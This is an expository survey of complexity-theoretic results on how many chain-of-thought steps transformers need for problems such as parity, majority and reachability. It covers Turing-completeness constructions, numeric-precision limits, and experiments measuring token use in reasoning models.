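When Merrill and Sabharwal wrote their paper, nobody knew whether ω was 2. If it is, Valiant's method brings parsing very close to quadratic time, and their condition rules out little.

The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) traces how the upper bound fell from about 2.371 in 2024 to 9/4 in October 2026, when OpenAI proved it for complex numbers and other researchers extended it to every field. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm. OpenAI proved the matching lower bound in a paper of 24 November. Valiant's parsing method therefore takes about n^2.25 operations, and algebraic matrix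 multiplication cannot reduce this to n².

A different parser might still succeed, because the lower bound applies only to arithmetic circuits, which add, subtract, multiply and divide. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) explains that these circuits need at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply matrices over any field, but that nobody has proved a comparable bound for Boolean circuits. Parsing needs only true-or-false matrices, so a parsing algorithm doesn't have to use arithmetic. Bill Gasarch, who wrote the post, reports that most people expect the same bound to hold for Boolean circuits and expect a proof to take a long time. He suggests that it could come in 35 days, given the pace of the previous two months.

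Even a Boolean bound of n^2.25 might not settle the question, because parsing could be easier than matrix multiplication. Lillian Lee showed in 2002 how to turn a fast parser into a fast method for multiplying Boolean (true-or-false) matrices, but a quadratic-time parser would yield only a method that takes about n^(8/3) operations. Faster methods already exist, so her result does not rule out a quadratic-time parser. Many other algorithms have running times that depend on ω, and Maier notes that the problems they solve may also have faster algorithms that avoid matrix multiplication.

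The condition in Merrill and Sabharwal's result therefore still applies as written, though it is now easier to believe that some context-free language needs more than linearly many steps. A parser that runs in soft-quadratic time would remove the objection, but it would not show that linearly many steps suffice, because simulating it move by move would take about n² steps.

### Separations that need no conjecture

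The advantage of written steps on the cups problem depends on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1. The time bound gives an advantage that doesn't depend on a conjecture, although it takes more steps. With t(n) = 0, the bound is soft time n², so a transformer that writes no steps can solve only problems in that class. The time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, shows that some problem can be solved in time n³ but not in soft time n². A transformer can solve that problem with about n³ written steps but not without any.

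The proof constructs such a problem, D. The input is a description of a Turing machine M followed by any amount of padding, with total length n. A simulating machine runs M on this same input, stopping after at most n³ of its own moves. The answer is "accept" if M rejects within that time, and "reject" otherwise.

If a transformer without written steps solved D, then by the time bound some Turing machine M* would solve D in time n², up to logarithmic factors. Simulating M* multiplies the running time by only a constant and a logarithmic factor. So when the input is M*'s own description with enough padding, the simulation finishes within n³ moves. The correct answer on that input is then the opposite of what M* outputs, which contradicts the assumption that M* solves D.

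A transformer with linearly many steps is subject to the same soft n² bound, so it can't solve D either. The same argument shows that for every c ≥ 1, some problem can be solved with n^(2c+1) steps but not with n^c. So no fixed polynomial number of steps is enough to solve every problem in P.

The proof works only because D is an artificial problem, though. D's answers are defined as the reverse of what machines output, so every fast machine is wrong on at least one input. The cups and road network problems are not defined in terms of machines, so proving that either takes more than soft quadratic time would require ruling out every possible fast algorithm.

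P-complete problems don't provide a natural example either. D translates into each of them, but the translation makes the input longer. For example, encoding D as a set of if-then rules requires writing out the n³ moves of its solution, which takes at least about n³ rules. An algorithm that runs in soft quadratic time on those rules would then take about n⁶ moves. This is consistent with what is known about D, which is only that it needs more than about n² moves.

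The argument can be extended to less artificial problems by using a more efficient translation. In 1984 Adachi, Iwata and Kasai used one to prove that certain pebble games, played by moving pebbles around a board, take time n^e to analyse, where e grows with the number of pebbles. The time bound then implies that a transformer needs at least about n^(e/2) written steps for such a game when e is greater than 2. No one has proved a comparable lower bound on time for most familiar problems in P, so proving that they need a minimum number of steps requires other methods.

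Li and colleagues' AC0 limit covers constant-precision transformers that answer directly or take logarithmically many steps. Parity, the simple and natural problem of deciding whether the number of 1s is odd, is provably outside AC0, so these transformers cannot compute it. Li and colleagues' circuit construction solves it with linearly many steps, using one token per gate. Seven NOT and AND gates compute whether exactly one of two bits is 1, so the parity of 1,000 bits takes 999 × 7 = 6,993 tokens. The vectors in that construction grow with log n, but the AC0 limit holds even for longer vectors, so vector length does not explain the difference.

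At log precision, parity doesn't show that steps add power, because some weights solve it in a single pass. Linearly many steps do help on some problem there if TC0 ≠ P, which is a weaker assumption than TC0 ≠ NC1. If they added nothing, every problem that a Turing machine solves in linear time would be in TC0. A problem that takes time n^c becomes a linear-time problem if one pads its inputs to length n^c, and a TC0 circuit can add the padding, so all of P would be in TC0.

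### Problems with no polynomial-length chain

NP is the class of problems for which a machine can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and its hardest members are called NP-complete. One of them is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true. A transformer can check a proposed solution in polynomially many steps, because checking is in P. If it could also decide in polynomially many steps whether a solution exists, for formulas of every size, P would equal NP.

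If the exponential-time hypothesis had been true, the time bound would have given a much stronger lower bound of roughly 2^(cn/2) written steps for 3-SAT on n variables. According to Computational Complexity, the OpenAI algorithm that refuted the hypothesis takes time 2 to the power of about n·log log n/√(log n), multiplied by a polynomial. That eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c > 0, but it is still far more than any polynomial. P ≠ NP would rule out a polynomial-length chain, but it wouldn't show that the chain must be exponentially long.

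P ≠ NP is itself unproved. The day after the matrix multiplication result, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now felt a proof was not far off. He had never expected proving a lower bound above 2 for ω to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

Some problems are known to lie outside P without assuming any conjecture. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who can force a win from a given chess position on an n × n board, with no limit on the length of the game, takes exponential time. So no transformer can solve this problem for every board size with polynomially many written steps.

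## How many steps particular problems need

Polynomially many steps are enough for every problem in P, but this leaves open whether a particular problem, such as parity, needs ten steps, √n or n². The time bound in the previous section helps little here, because it gives a lower bound on steps only for problems that provably take more than about n² machine moves. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that for specific problems in P, theorists have proved almost no lower bounds beyond the trivial one of n moves.

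A transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token per move, so a proof that some problem needs n² chain-of-thought steps would also prove that a Turing machine needs about n² moves to solve it. Such proofs have been extremely hard to find, even for NP-complete problems, according to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025). For a familiar problem, the most one can realistically hope to prove is that the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length.

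Both teams prove linear bounds by restricting what a single forward pass can do. Amiri and colleagues allow only unique hard attention, in which each head reads exactly one position. Tomlinson and colleagues limit how much information can pass from one part of the text to another.

### Fixing the input until the answer is settled

Amiri and colleagues restrict only the attention in their networks, by keeping the numbers of layers and heads constant. The vectors can have any length, each input length can have its own network, and the vocabulary for the written tokens can grow. By their Theorem 3.3, if such networks compute a function in fewer than linearly many steps, then one can settle its output on long inputs by fixing an arbitrarily small fraction of the input symbols, whatever the remaining symbols are.

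Parity has no such shortcut, because its answer can't be determined until every bit is known. It therefore needs a number of steps linear in the input length, so writing the running parity after each bit is optimal up to a constant factor.

This doesn't follow just from the fact that a head reads only one position per pass and every bit matters, because the whole input determines which position the head reads. For example, a single head can check whether all n bits are 1 by giving 0s a higher score than 1s, so that it reads a 0 if there is one. The network needs no written steps for this problem, even though every bit matters.

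The proof for parity has two stages. The first uses a method that Michael Hahn published in 2020, which fixes a small share of the input bits so that they capture the heads' attention. Every vector the network computes at an input position then depends on at most c input bits, where c doesn't grow with n.

The second stage goes through the written tokens in order. If the open bits can no longer affect any earlier token, the next pass starts from a known token, so the query of each head in its first layer is also known. Each head has a highest score that any position could reach under any setting of the open bits. The key at that position depends on at most c bits, and fixing them makes the position reach that score. The head then attends to this position whatever the other bits are. Repeating this for all H heads in each of the L layers determines the next token and fixes at most c·H·L bits.

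Fixing at most c·H·L·t input bits is enough to determine the answer after a chain of t steps. If t grows more slowly than n, this leaves some bits unfixed on long inputs. Flipping one of them changes the parity but not the answer, so the network is wrong on one of the two inputs.

The constant in this bound is tiny. For bit strings, each layer replaces c by c·(2^c·k·H + 1), where k is a whole number. Even with one head and k = 1, c goes from 1 to 3, then 27, then about 3.6 billion. For a three-layer network, the proof guarantees only about one step per 11 billion input bits. It shows how the number of steps grows with input length, but the bound is too small to be useful for inputs of practical length.

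The same theorem covers majority, since the outcome can still depend on the remaining bits after 40% are fixed. Amiri and colleagues prove that a regular language either lies in AC0 and needs no steps, or needs linearly many. The cups problem lies outside AC0, so under unique hard attention it can't be solved with a chain of √n steps, a possibility that Merrill and Sabharwal's Theorem 1 left open.

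### Multiplication, medians and graphs

Amiri and colleagues state the following bounds, all up to constant factors.

| Problem | Steps needed | Steps that suffice | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N | write the running parity |
| Middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers | N | N log N | fast Fourier transform |
| Median of N numbers | N | N | write the lower half in increasing order |
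| Reachability in an acyclic graph with V vertices and E edges | E log V | E log V | breadth-first search |

The middle digit of a product is the hardest to compute because it depends on the parity of about N products of digit pairs, plus the carries. Addition needs no written steps in this model. School multiplication takes about N² steps, so the construction uses Schönhage and Strassen's faster method. It treats the digits of each number as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates both polynomials at many points. It then multiplies the two values at each point and converts the results back into digits.

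Each conversion takes about N log N steps, each of which combines two earlier numbers. Their addresses depend only on N, so the position vectors can store them, as in the circuit construction. The written numbers come from a vocabulary that grows with N, and a fixed vocabulary would add a factor of about log log N.

The lower bound for graphs comes from encoding parity as a graph. Each stage has an "odd" and an "even" vertex. A 0 in the input connects each vertex to the one with the same label in the next stage, and a 1 connects each vertex to the one with the opposite label. There is a path from the even vertex at the start to the even vertex at the end exactly when the number of 1s is even. In a graph with V vertices and E edges, writing down an edge takes about 2 log V bits, so a bound of E log V is linear in the length of the input.

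The printed proof has a gap here. It relies on the claim that fixing a small share of the edges doesn't determine reachability, but Theorem 3.3 is about fixing a small share of the bits, which could be spread over all the edges. If the last bit of each vertex number shows which side the vertex is on, fixing that bit everywhere determines the answer and uses only two bits per edge. The factor log V therefore needs a further argument. The median proof has the same gap if the length of the numbers grows with N.

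### Exact counts for a single layer

In *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025) show that the number of steps a single layer with one unique-hard-attention head needs to compute a function is exactly the function's rank, a quantity from learning theory. Rank can be defined by a guessing game in which one player knows the input and the other asks questions of the form "is the i-th letter b?" The rank is the smallest number r such that the second player can always work out the function's value after at most r "yes" answers, with any number of "no" answers allowed.

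An attention head can find the first "yes" in a whole list of such questions in one step. It scores each combination of position and letter by its place in the list, with earlier ones scoring higher, so the highest-scoring combination in the input is the first "yes". But each step reveals only one such combination, so the number of steps can't be lower than the rank.

Parity on n bits has rank n, because the questioner needs every bit and every answer could be a "yes". Finding the position of the k-th 1 takes exactly k steps if n is at least k² + k. In pointer chasing, the input lists the values of a function φ, and the task is to start at 1 and apply φ t times. This takes exactly t steps if n > 2t. For the last two problems, adding any fixed number of heads doesn't change the number of steps needed on long enough inputs. Barceló and colleagues let each step pass on a whole vector instead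 of a token, which makes the lower bounds stronger.

More layers or another kind of attention can remove the need for these steps. With saturated attention, one layer can compute a running count of 1s, and a later layer can use the layer-norm hash to find the position where the count reaches k, all in one pass.

### Limiting what crosses a cut

Tomlinson and colleagues use the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), a model of transformers that Schnabel and colleagues introduced in 2025. Cut the text, including any written tokens, at an arbitrary point. Only two things can cross from the part before the cut to the part after it:

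- a summary of a bits, computed from the earlier part alone, since earlier positions can't attend to later ones
- b tokens from the earlier part, selected by scores that may depend on the later part.

These and the text after the cut must determine the next token, wherever the cut falls. The model limits only communication, so the functions that produce the summary, the scores and the next token can be anything, even uncomputable. Its central assumption, that a and b stay constant as the input grows, is a hypothesis about how much information real transformers can pass on accurately.

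Under this assumption, majority needs linearly many steps. The proof is easiest to follow with a = b = 1. Suppose a network always decides whether a string has more 1s than 0s by writing t tokens. Take three beginnings that are identical except for three bits, either 111, 011 or 001, and cut the text right after the beginning. The summary is a single bit, so by the pigeonhole principle two of the beginnings have the same summary.

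Suppose these are the inputs with 111 and 011, and both continue with 001. In these six bits, the first input has four 1s and two 0s, and the second has three of each. If the remaining bits, which are the same in both inputs, contain equally many 0s and 1s, the correct answers are "yes" for the first input and "no" for the second. The other two pairs also have continuations that give them different answers.

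The one attended token could still reveal the difference, so the shared part consists of decoys, placed where the network's scores for a 0 or a 1 are highest. The scores can change with every written token, so each step may need another decoy 0 and another decoy 1. 6t decoys of each kind are enough to cover two possible summaries, three continuations and t steps. On both inputs, the network now has the same summary, attended token and text after the cut. It therefore writes the same first token, then the same second token, and eventually the same answer, which is wrong for one of the inputs.

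These inputs have 12t + 6 bits, so a string of 1,206 bits needs more than 100 tokens. With larger a and b, the general argument needs 2b·2^a·(2^a + 1) decoys per step. This is still a constant, so the number of steps must grow linearly with input length.

Tomlinson and colleagues prove similar bounds for two other problems. In triplet matching, the task is to decide whether two numbers on a list, added to the last number, give a multiple of a given modulus. In reachability, the task is to decide whether a network of one-way roads leads from one place to another.

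| Problem | Steps needed | Steps that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of n bits | n | n log n |
| Triplet matching on n numbers | n | n |
| Reachability with V vertices and E edges | E | V² |
| Pointer chasing with k jumps | at least some, if k grows with n | k |

For majority, the network writes the running count in binary after each bit. For triplet matching, it takes each number in turn, writes down the partner that would complete the triplet, and checks whether the list contains it. The upper and lower bounds for reachability match when the graph has about V² edges. A problem too hard for a single step can still need far fewer than n steps, as in pointer chasing, where k could be √n or log n.

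The constructions use a stricter version of the model because the original has a loophole. If the network first copies out the input, one side of any cut contains a complete copy, and the unlimited functions can then solve any yes-or-no problem, even an undecidable one, so n + 1 tokens are always enough. The stricter version prevents this by requiring that the same limited communication can also produce the summary.

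### What "needs n steps" depends on

In the prefix-oracle model, parity needs no steps. The summary is one bit, the parity of the part before the cut, and combining it with the part after the cut gives the answer. The same method works for every regular language, with the automaton's state as the summary. For the cups problem, a three-bit summary is enough.

| Problem | Unique hard attention | Prefix oracle | Saturated attention, log precision |
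|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | linear | none | none |
| Majority | linear | at least linear | none |
| Five cups | linear | none | linear is enough, and logarithmic is not if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

The models give different step counts because different operations are hard in each. Unique hard attention can't count. The prefix oracle can't pass on a count, which takes about log n bits, but it can track any finite automaton because its computation is unlimited. Saturated attention counts in one pass and has trouble only with long chains of dependent operations.

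The claim that parity "needs n steps" is incomplete unless it specifies what one pass can do. The majority bound depends just as much on this assumption. A ten-bit summary can hold the exact count for a prefix of up to 1,023 bits, which makes majority easy at that length. With a = 10 and b = 1, the decoy argument guarantees only one step per 2.1 million input bits. Real transformers pass on vectors with thousands of entries, and experiments are needed to measure how many of their bits a trained network uses reliably.

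Amiri and colleagues acknowledge that softmax attention can do things unique hard attention can't. They defend their bounds by arguing that the answers to all four of their problems are highly sensitive to changes in single input bits, and that transformers struggle to learn such functions without written steps. They consider it an open problem whether some other type of transformer could learn a chain of fewer than linearly many steps for any of the four.

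### How many tokens models use

Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now older models, on majority, triplet matching and reachability. They used problem sizes of 5, 11, 25, 51, 75 and 101, with 250 "yes" and 250 "no" instances of each. The reachability graphs had at most three edges per vertex.

With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to chance. At its low, medium and high reasoning settings, it was almost perfect, and its token use grew roughly linearly with problem size. Tomlinson and colleagues give no fitted exponent, and a twentyfold range of sizes is too narrow to clearly distinguish linear growth from n log n growth.

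Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and triplet matching at size 101, or more than 80 per item, yet its accuracy on majority fell to about 75%. Its token use on triplet matching and reachability levels off somewhat as the inputs grow, but far above GPT-5.2's, so this is not evidence that a sublinear chain of thought would be enough.

For comparison, GPT-5.2 solved three problems that are easy in the prefix-oracle model. Its token use levelled off when it found the largest number in a list or compared two strings. It kept rising when it had to find the rightmost even number, but much less than on the hard problems.

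On parity, trained models' behaviour looks more like the unique-hard-attention bound. Amiri and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini strings of 10 to 70 bits, and the length of the correct solutions grew at least linearly with input length. The same was true for multiplication and medians. DeepSeek-R1 copied out every bit, counted the 1s and checked whether the count was even. This turned parity into a counting problem, which the prefix oracle can't solve without writing steps.

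In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on addition, bracket matching, parity and looking up a list item, with up to 500 items. The length of correct answers grew roughly as a power of the number of items, and neither the exponent nor the constant multiplying it changed much with model size. But larger models could handle longer inputs. On the addition task, the scale over which accuracy decayed rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest.

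The number of tokens a model uses on a problem is a poor guide to the problem's worst-case running time. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Complexity*, ran five open-weight models on twelve problems with 10 to 100 numbers and found rank correlations of only 0.01 to 0.21 between average output length and worst-case running time. Models often solve search problems by trying a few plausible candidates, but they have to write out a long list to sort. The theorems concern the hardest inputs of each length, and randomly generated inputs may be much easier.

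The number of tokens a model uses on a problem doesn't show how many it needs, because it may write more than necessary or give up early. On failed attempts at mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 101,700 tokens at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026).

### Accuracy on a limited budget

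A more direct test is to restrict the number of tokens and measure accuracy. Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked it to solve each problem in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On triplet matching and reachability, 50 and 100 words recovered only part of the accuracy lost without reasoning. With 200 words, the model was almost perfect even at size 101. That is about two words per item, which is consistent with a linear requirement but much less than the model's internal reasoning used.

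The majority results are hard to interpret because GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step or immediately gave a total that was sometimes wrong. Its failures on this task therefore don't show that the word limit was too low.

Wu and colleagues instead cut off finished chains of thought at budgets from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens and asked for an answer at each point. For lists of 80 numbers, a 253-billion-parameter Nemotron model needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy on sorting than on subset sum, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers add up to a target. On another search problem, finding four numbers whose sum is closest to a target, accuracy at 10,000 tokens didn't fall steadily as the lists grew.

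*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) studies networks that have already been trained. If a chain of thought raises such a network's accuracy on a task above what any constant-depth circuit family can reach, the chain must contain a sequence of tokens that each depend on earlier ones, and this sequence must get longer as the input does. In experiments with open-weight reasoning models, chains of bounded length helped less as the inputs got longer.

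## How the theorems depend on attention, precision and model size

The number of steps a problem needs depends on what a single forward pass can do, and so do the constructions for automata and Turing machines. Merrill and Sabharwal use one set of weights for inputs of every length, but they assume saturated attention, log precision and the two architectural changes mentioned earlier: strict causal masking (no position attends to itself) and projected normalisation (a layer can normalise part of a vector).

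| Assumption | Theorem 1 (automata) | Theorem 2 (Turing machines) | Theorems 3 and 4 (upper bounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated attention | needed | needed | not needed |
| Log precision | needed | needed | needed |
| Strict causal masking | not needed | needed | not needed |
| Projected normalisation | needed | needed | not needed |

Theorem 2 needs strict masking because each token's query and key contain the hash of the same head position. If a token could attend to itself, its own key would always be the latest match, and the network would never attend to the earlier token that recorded the write. The version in the lecture slides avoids this problem by using the head's position before the move.

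Merrill and Sabharwal credit David Chiang with noticing that the transformer in an earlier version of their paper didn't match standard ones, which normalise the whole vector before each part of a layer. The whole vector also contains entries for the token and the machine's state, which are usually much larger than x/i and 1/i and so largely determine the vector's length. Normalising therefore doesn't remove the factor 1/i, and two positions with the same count would get different vectors.

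The proofs also normalise several parts of a vector at once. Chiang showed in 2024 that k + 1 layers that each apply one projected normalisation can replace a single layer that applies k. The first k layers each normalise one part and store the result, and the last layer normalises all the results together. Each part has length 1 by then, so the last normalisation only divides everything by √k, which larger weights can undo.

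### What the layer-norm hash demands of the hardware

The gap in score between a match and a near miss is about 1/(2n⁴), or 5 × 10⁻⁹ at n = 100. That is enough for saturated attention, but softmax would give positions 99, 100 and 101 nearly equal weight. To put 99% of the weight on position 100, the network would have to multiply all the scores by about a billion, or by about ten trillion at n = 1,000.

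The penalties used to select the latest of several writes must be even smaller. Near position 100, the penalties for neighbouring positions differ by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

Ordinary number formats can't store such differences. The largest number below 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used for language models, is 1 − 1/256. In fp16, the other common 16-bit format, it is 1 − 1/2048. A near miss of 0.999999995 therefore rounds to 1 in both formats, and also in 32-bit numbers.

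Errors start much earlier if the network also rounds the hashes. Brösamle and Eckstein give positions where a rounded hash scores higher against its neighbour than against itself, so the network reads the wrong tape cell.

| Number format | Cell under the head | Cell the network reads |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 6 |
| fp16 | 8 | 7 |
| 32-bit | 61 | 60 |
| 64-bit | 7,875 | 7,874 |

In bfloat16, the first coordinate of the hash rounds to 0.6992 for both 6 and 7, while the second rounds to 0.1162 for 6 and 0.1001 for 7. The hash of 7 then scores 0.998 against itself and 1.001 against the hash of 6.

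This doesn't contradict the theorems, because log precision, unlike real hardware, allows the number of bits to grow with n. Resolving a gap of 1/(2n⁴) takes about 28 bits at n = 100 and about 67 at n = 100,000.

### Softmax attention can count

The delicate part of the Turing machine construction is finding the latest write to a cell. *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids this step by simulating a counter machine. Each of the machine's rules tests whether certain counters are zero or positive, then adds a fixed number to each. With enough counters, such machines can compute anything a Turing machine can.

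Each token names the rule that the machine has just applied. A counter's value is its starting value plus all the changes so far, regardless of their order. The network therefore needs only the frequency of each rule in the text, which softmax attention can compute by giving every position the same weight.

To check whether a text contains an even number of a's, the machine starts a counter at the number of a's and keeps subtracting 2. On the input abaaba, which has four a's, the network writes "subtract", "subtract" and "accept". With three a's, the counter goes from 3 to 1 to −1, where no rule applies, so the network rejects the input.

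The proof still idealises the network by multiplying the attention scores by log n and using units that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Ordinary ReLU units can approximate this jump as closely as needed for texts up to any fixed length.

The method relies on counts, which don't record the order of letters. Without information about positions, it works when the order doesn't matter, or when each letter appears in a single block, as in aaabbb, but Jiang and colleagues prove that it can't recognise palindromes. To handle arbitrary languages, they add a relative position encoding that is the same for every machine, and encode the input in the length of the text.

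For the input bba, the network writes dummy tokens until the text is 17 tokens long. In binary, 17 is 10001, and the digits after the first zero, 001, mark the position of the a. The network then adds a marker and continues until the text is 22 tokens long. In binary, 22 is 10110, and the digits after the first zero, 110, mark the positions of the two b's. The two lengths become the starting values of two counters. For an input of 20 letters, the text must reach at least 2²¹ tokens, or about two million, before the counter machine takes its first step.

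The simulation can also be extremely slow, because a counter machine may need exponentially more steps than the Turing machine it simulates. According to Brösamle and Eckstein, simulating a Turing machine that makes t moves takes a number of tokens exponential in t and t bits of precision. The proof therefore shows that softmax transformers are Turing-complete, but not that polynomially many steps are enough for every problem in P.

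Turing completeness doesn't require a powerful type of attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that even unique hard attention, which can't count in one pass, is enough if the chain of thought can be arbitrarily long. The type of attention matters more for how many steps a computation takes.

### Three values and a slowly growing network

Brösamle and Eckstein simulate the Turing machine directly, using a number of tokens proportional to its running time. They use softmax attention and low precision, and let the network grow with the logarithm of the maximum running time.

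In their construction, the vector entries are −1, 0 or 1. As in the circuit construction, an address is a binary number written with the digits −1 and 1. Each matching digit adds 1 to the dot product of two addresses and each differing digit subtracts 1, so a wrong address scores at least 2 below the right one, however long the text is. Attention then divides the scores by the square root of the key length, which grows only slowly.

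With such clear gaps, moderate weights can make softmax behave like saturated attention. For texts of up to 65,536 tokens and keys of 128 entries, multiplying the queries and keys by about 13.3 is enough. At that length, the layer-norm hash would need a factor of more than ten billion.

This network needs additional layers. Merrill and Sabharwal find the tape head by averaging its moves, but this network can't store the resulting fraction. Instead, it writes the head positions in binary every r tokens, where r is the number of digits in an address, and adds the moves made since then in successive layers. It finds the latest write to a cell by binary search, which also takes a number of layers proportional to r. In total, the network has about 8 + 5r/2 layers.

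Real hardware also rounds the attention weights. To correct the errors, Brösamle and Eckstein follow each attention step with a feedforward block that moves any entry within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 back to that value. This doubles the number of layers. The same correction would be impractical for the hash, because its entries can take more values as the text gets longer, so the block would have to grow too.

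A 96-layer network with the dimensions of GPT-3 could use this construction on texts of up to 65,536 tokens, long enough for a Turing machine to make about 8,000 moves. Its feedforward blocks would have room for a machine with three tapes, ten symbols and 49 states. Doubling the text length takes about five more layers. In this construction, bfloat16 is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

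### Constant size, with the context as a queue

In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) keep both the precision and the number of parameters constant. Their transformer has one layer with one attention head and simulates a Post machine, a finite automaton with a queue. In each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue and adds one at the back.

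The context window serves as the queue. If the simulated Turing machine uses s tape cells, the last s or so tokens hold the tape's contents as a loop, and each token also records the machine's state. In every pass, the network reads the oldest token, applies a rule and writes a new token, and the oldest then drops out of the window. Attention can find the oldest token without a hash because the position encoding gives it a score of 2, the current token a score of 1 and all others 0. The encoding has to change with s, but the other parameters stay the same.

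This method is slow because the network may have to copy the whole tape to carry out one move. A computation of t moves on a tape of s cells takes on the order of t·s tokens. A million moves on a tape of 1,000 cells would take about a billion tokens, compared with a million in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction.

The table compares the constructions, leaving out constant factors. The simulated Turing machine's running time is t, and its memory is s. Where the network or its precision has to grow, t or s is the largest value the network must handle.

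| Construction | Depth | Width | Bits of precision | Steps | Parameters | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | constant | constant | log t | t | constant | saturated |
| Li and colleagues (circuits) | constant | log t | constant | t log t | t(log t)² | softmax |
| Jiang and colleagues | constant | constant | t | exponential in t | constant | softmax |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | log t | log t | log log t | t | (log t)³ | softmax |
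| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | log s | log s | log log s | t | (log s)³ | softmax |
| Li and Wang | constant | constant | constant | t·s | constant | saturated |

No row combines softmax attention, a constant-size network and a number of steps proportional to t. In a later paper, Li and Wang reduced the number of tokens per machine move to about s^(1/k), where k is any fixed whole number and a larger k requires more attention heads or layers.

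*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) builds on that version. Looping through the same layers L times for each token shortens both the text and the window by a factor of L. The construction also works with softmax attention, under a particular model of finite-precision arithmetic. However, it starts with the input already stored in the network's cache of keys and values, and Zhou and Lu don't show that the network could produce this arrangement by reading a prompt.

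### Context that grows with memory instead of time

A context of s tokens can support a computation that runs for far more than s steps. Li and Wang prove that transformers of constant size with a window proportional to s(n) solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves with memory proportional to s(n), when s(n) is at least n. The queue construction shows that the transformer can simulate the Turing machine. In the other direction, a Turing machine simulates the transformer and stores only the tokens in the current window.

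With a window of polynomial length and no limit on the number of steps, these transformers therefore solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. Solving Sokoban puzzles of arbitrary size, for example, takes only polynomial memory, but researchers generally believe it takes more than polynomial time.

The periodic summaries that Brösamle and Eckstein analyse achieve the same saving without copying the tape for every move. For t = 1,000,000 moves on s = 1,000 cells, the context shrinks from millions of tokens to thousands. Each new token also has fewer earlier tokens to attend to, so the total work of attention falls from about t² comparisons to about t·s, a factor of 1,000 here. The network's size also depends on s. An earlier scheme, PENCIL, had already tied context length to memory, but its proof used saturated attention and log precision.

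### The Sudoku experiment

Brösamle and Eckstein tested whether their theory predicts what small transformers can learn. They trained the models to imitate a Sudoku solver that picks an empty cell with the fewest possible digits, tries one of them, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Some models wrote out the solver's entire record. Others wrote a summary about every 512 tokens, containing the puzzle's given digits and the current series of guesses, and continued from that summary.

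With summaries, six layers were enough to learn the algorithm well, and more layers added little. Without summaries, a six-layer model trained on records of up to 16,384 tokens did badly on long puzzles, even those well below that limit. Proofs that rely on log precision suggest using more precise numbers for longer texts, while Brösamle and Eckstein's construction suggests using a larger network. They tried both and also trained the original model for longer.

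| Change to the six-layer model | Result on long records |
|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers instead of bfloat16 | no improvement |
| 50 billion training tokens instead of 20 billion | still poor, though short records improved substantially |
| eight layers instead of six | nearly perfect up to the training limit |

The 32-bit result is weaker evidence against a precision bottleneck than it seems, because the layer-norm hash confuses positions 60 and 61 even with 32 bits. A model that relied on it would still fail on records of thousands of tokens. The eight-layer model is more informative, because its success in bfloat16 shows that 16-bit numbers are precise enough for this task. It doesn't show that the model uses anything like binary addresses, since larger models tend to do better for many reasons. Brösamle and Eckstein caution that a six-layer model might succeed with longer training and other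 settings.

Models with summaries could solve Sudoku puzzles that required far longer reasoning than any in their training data. A 12-layer model trained on puzzles whose full records had at most 4,096 tokens solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles in the test set, whose full records would have had between one and nine million tokens. A hard puzzle takes the solver more time but about the same amount of memory, so the model never needed a much longer context than in training.

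### A fixed window

A deployed model has a maximum window that doesn't grow with the time or memory a computation uses. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, therefore argue that most proofs of Turing completeness don't apply to real models. If the window or the precision must grow with the input, they say, the proof describes a family of transformers, whereas Turing completeness requires a single system that handles inputs of every length. They accept such proofs as results about the resources a computation needs.

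Their description fits the circuit construction better than it fits Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions. The circuit construction has a separate table for each input length, while in Merrill and Sabharwal's, only the arithmetic needs more digits as the text grows.

Cui and colleagues show that the computing power of a transformer with a fixed context window and fixed precision depends on what the surrounding software does with text that doesn't fit in the window. They take the last two rows of this table from work by Dale Schuurmans and others.

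| Handling of text beyond the window | What the system can compute |
|---|---|
| replace the window's contents with a summary | regular languages at most |
| drop the oldest token and add one new token at the end | what a Turing machine can do with memory proportional to the input |
| drop the oldest token and add up to two at the end | anything a Turing machine can |
| read from and write to an external memory | anything a Turing machine can |

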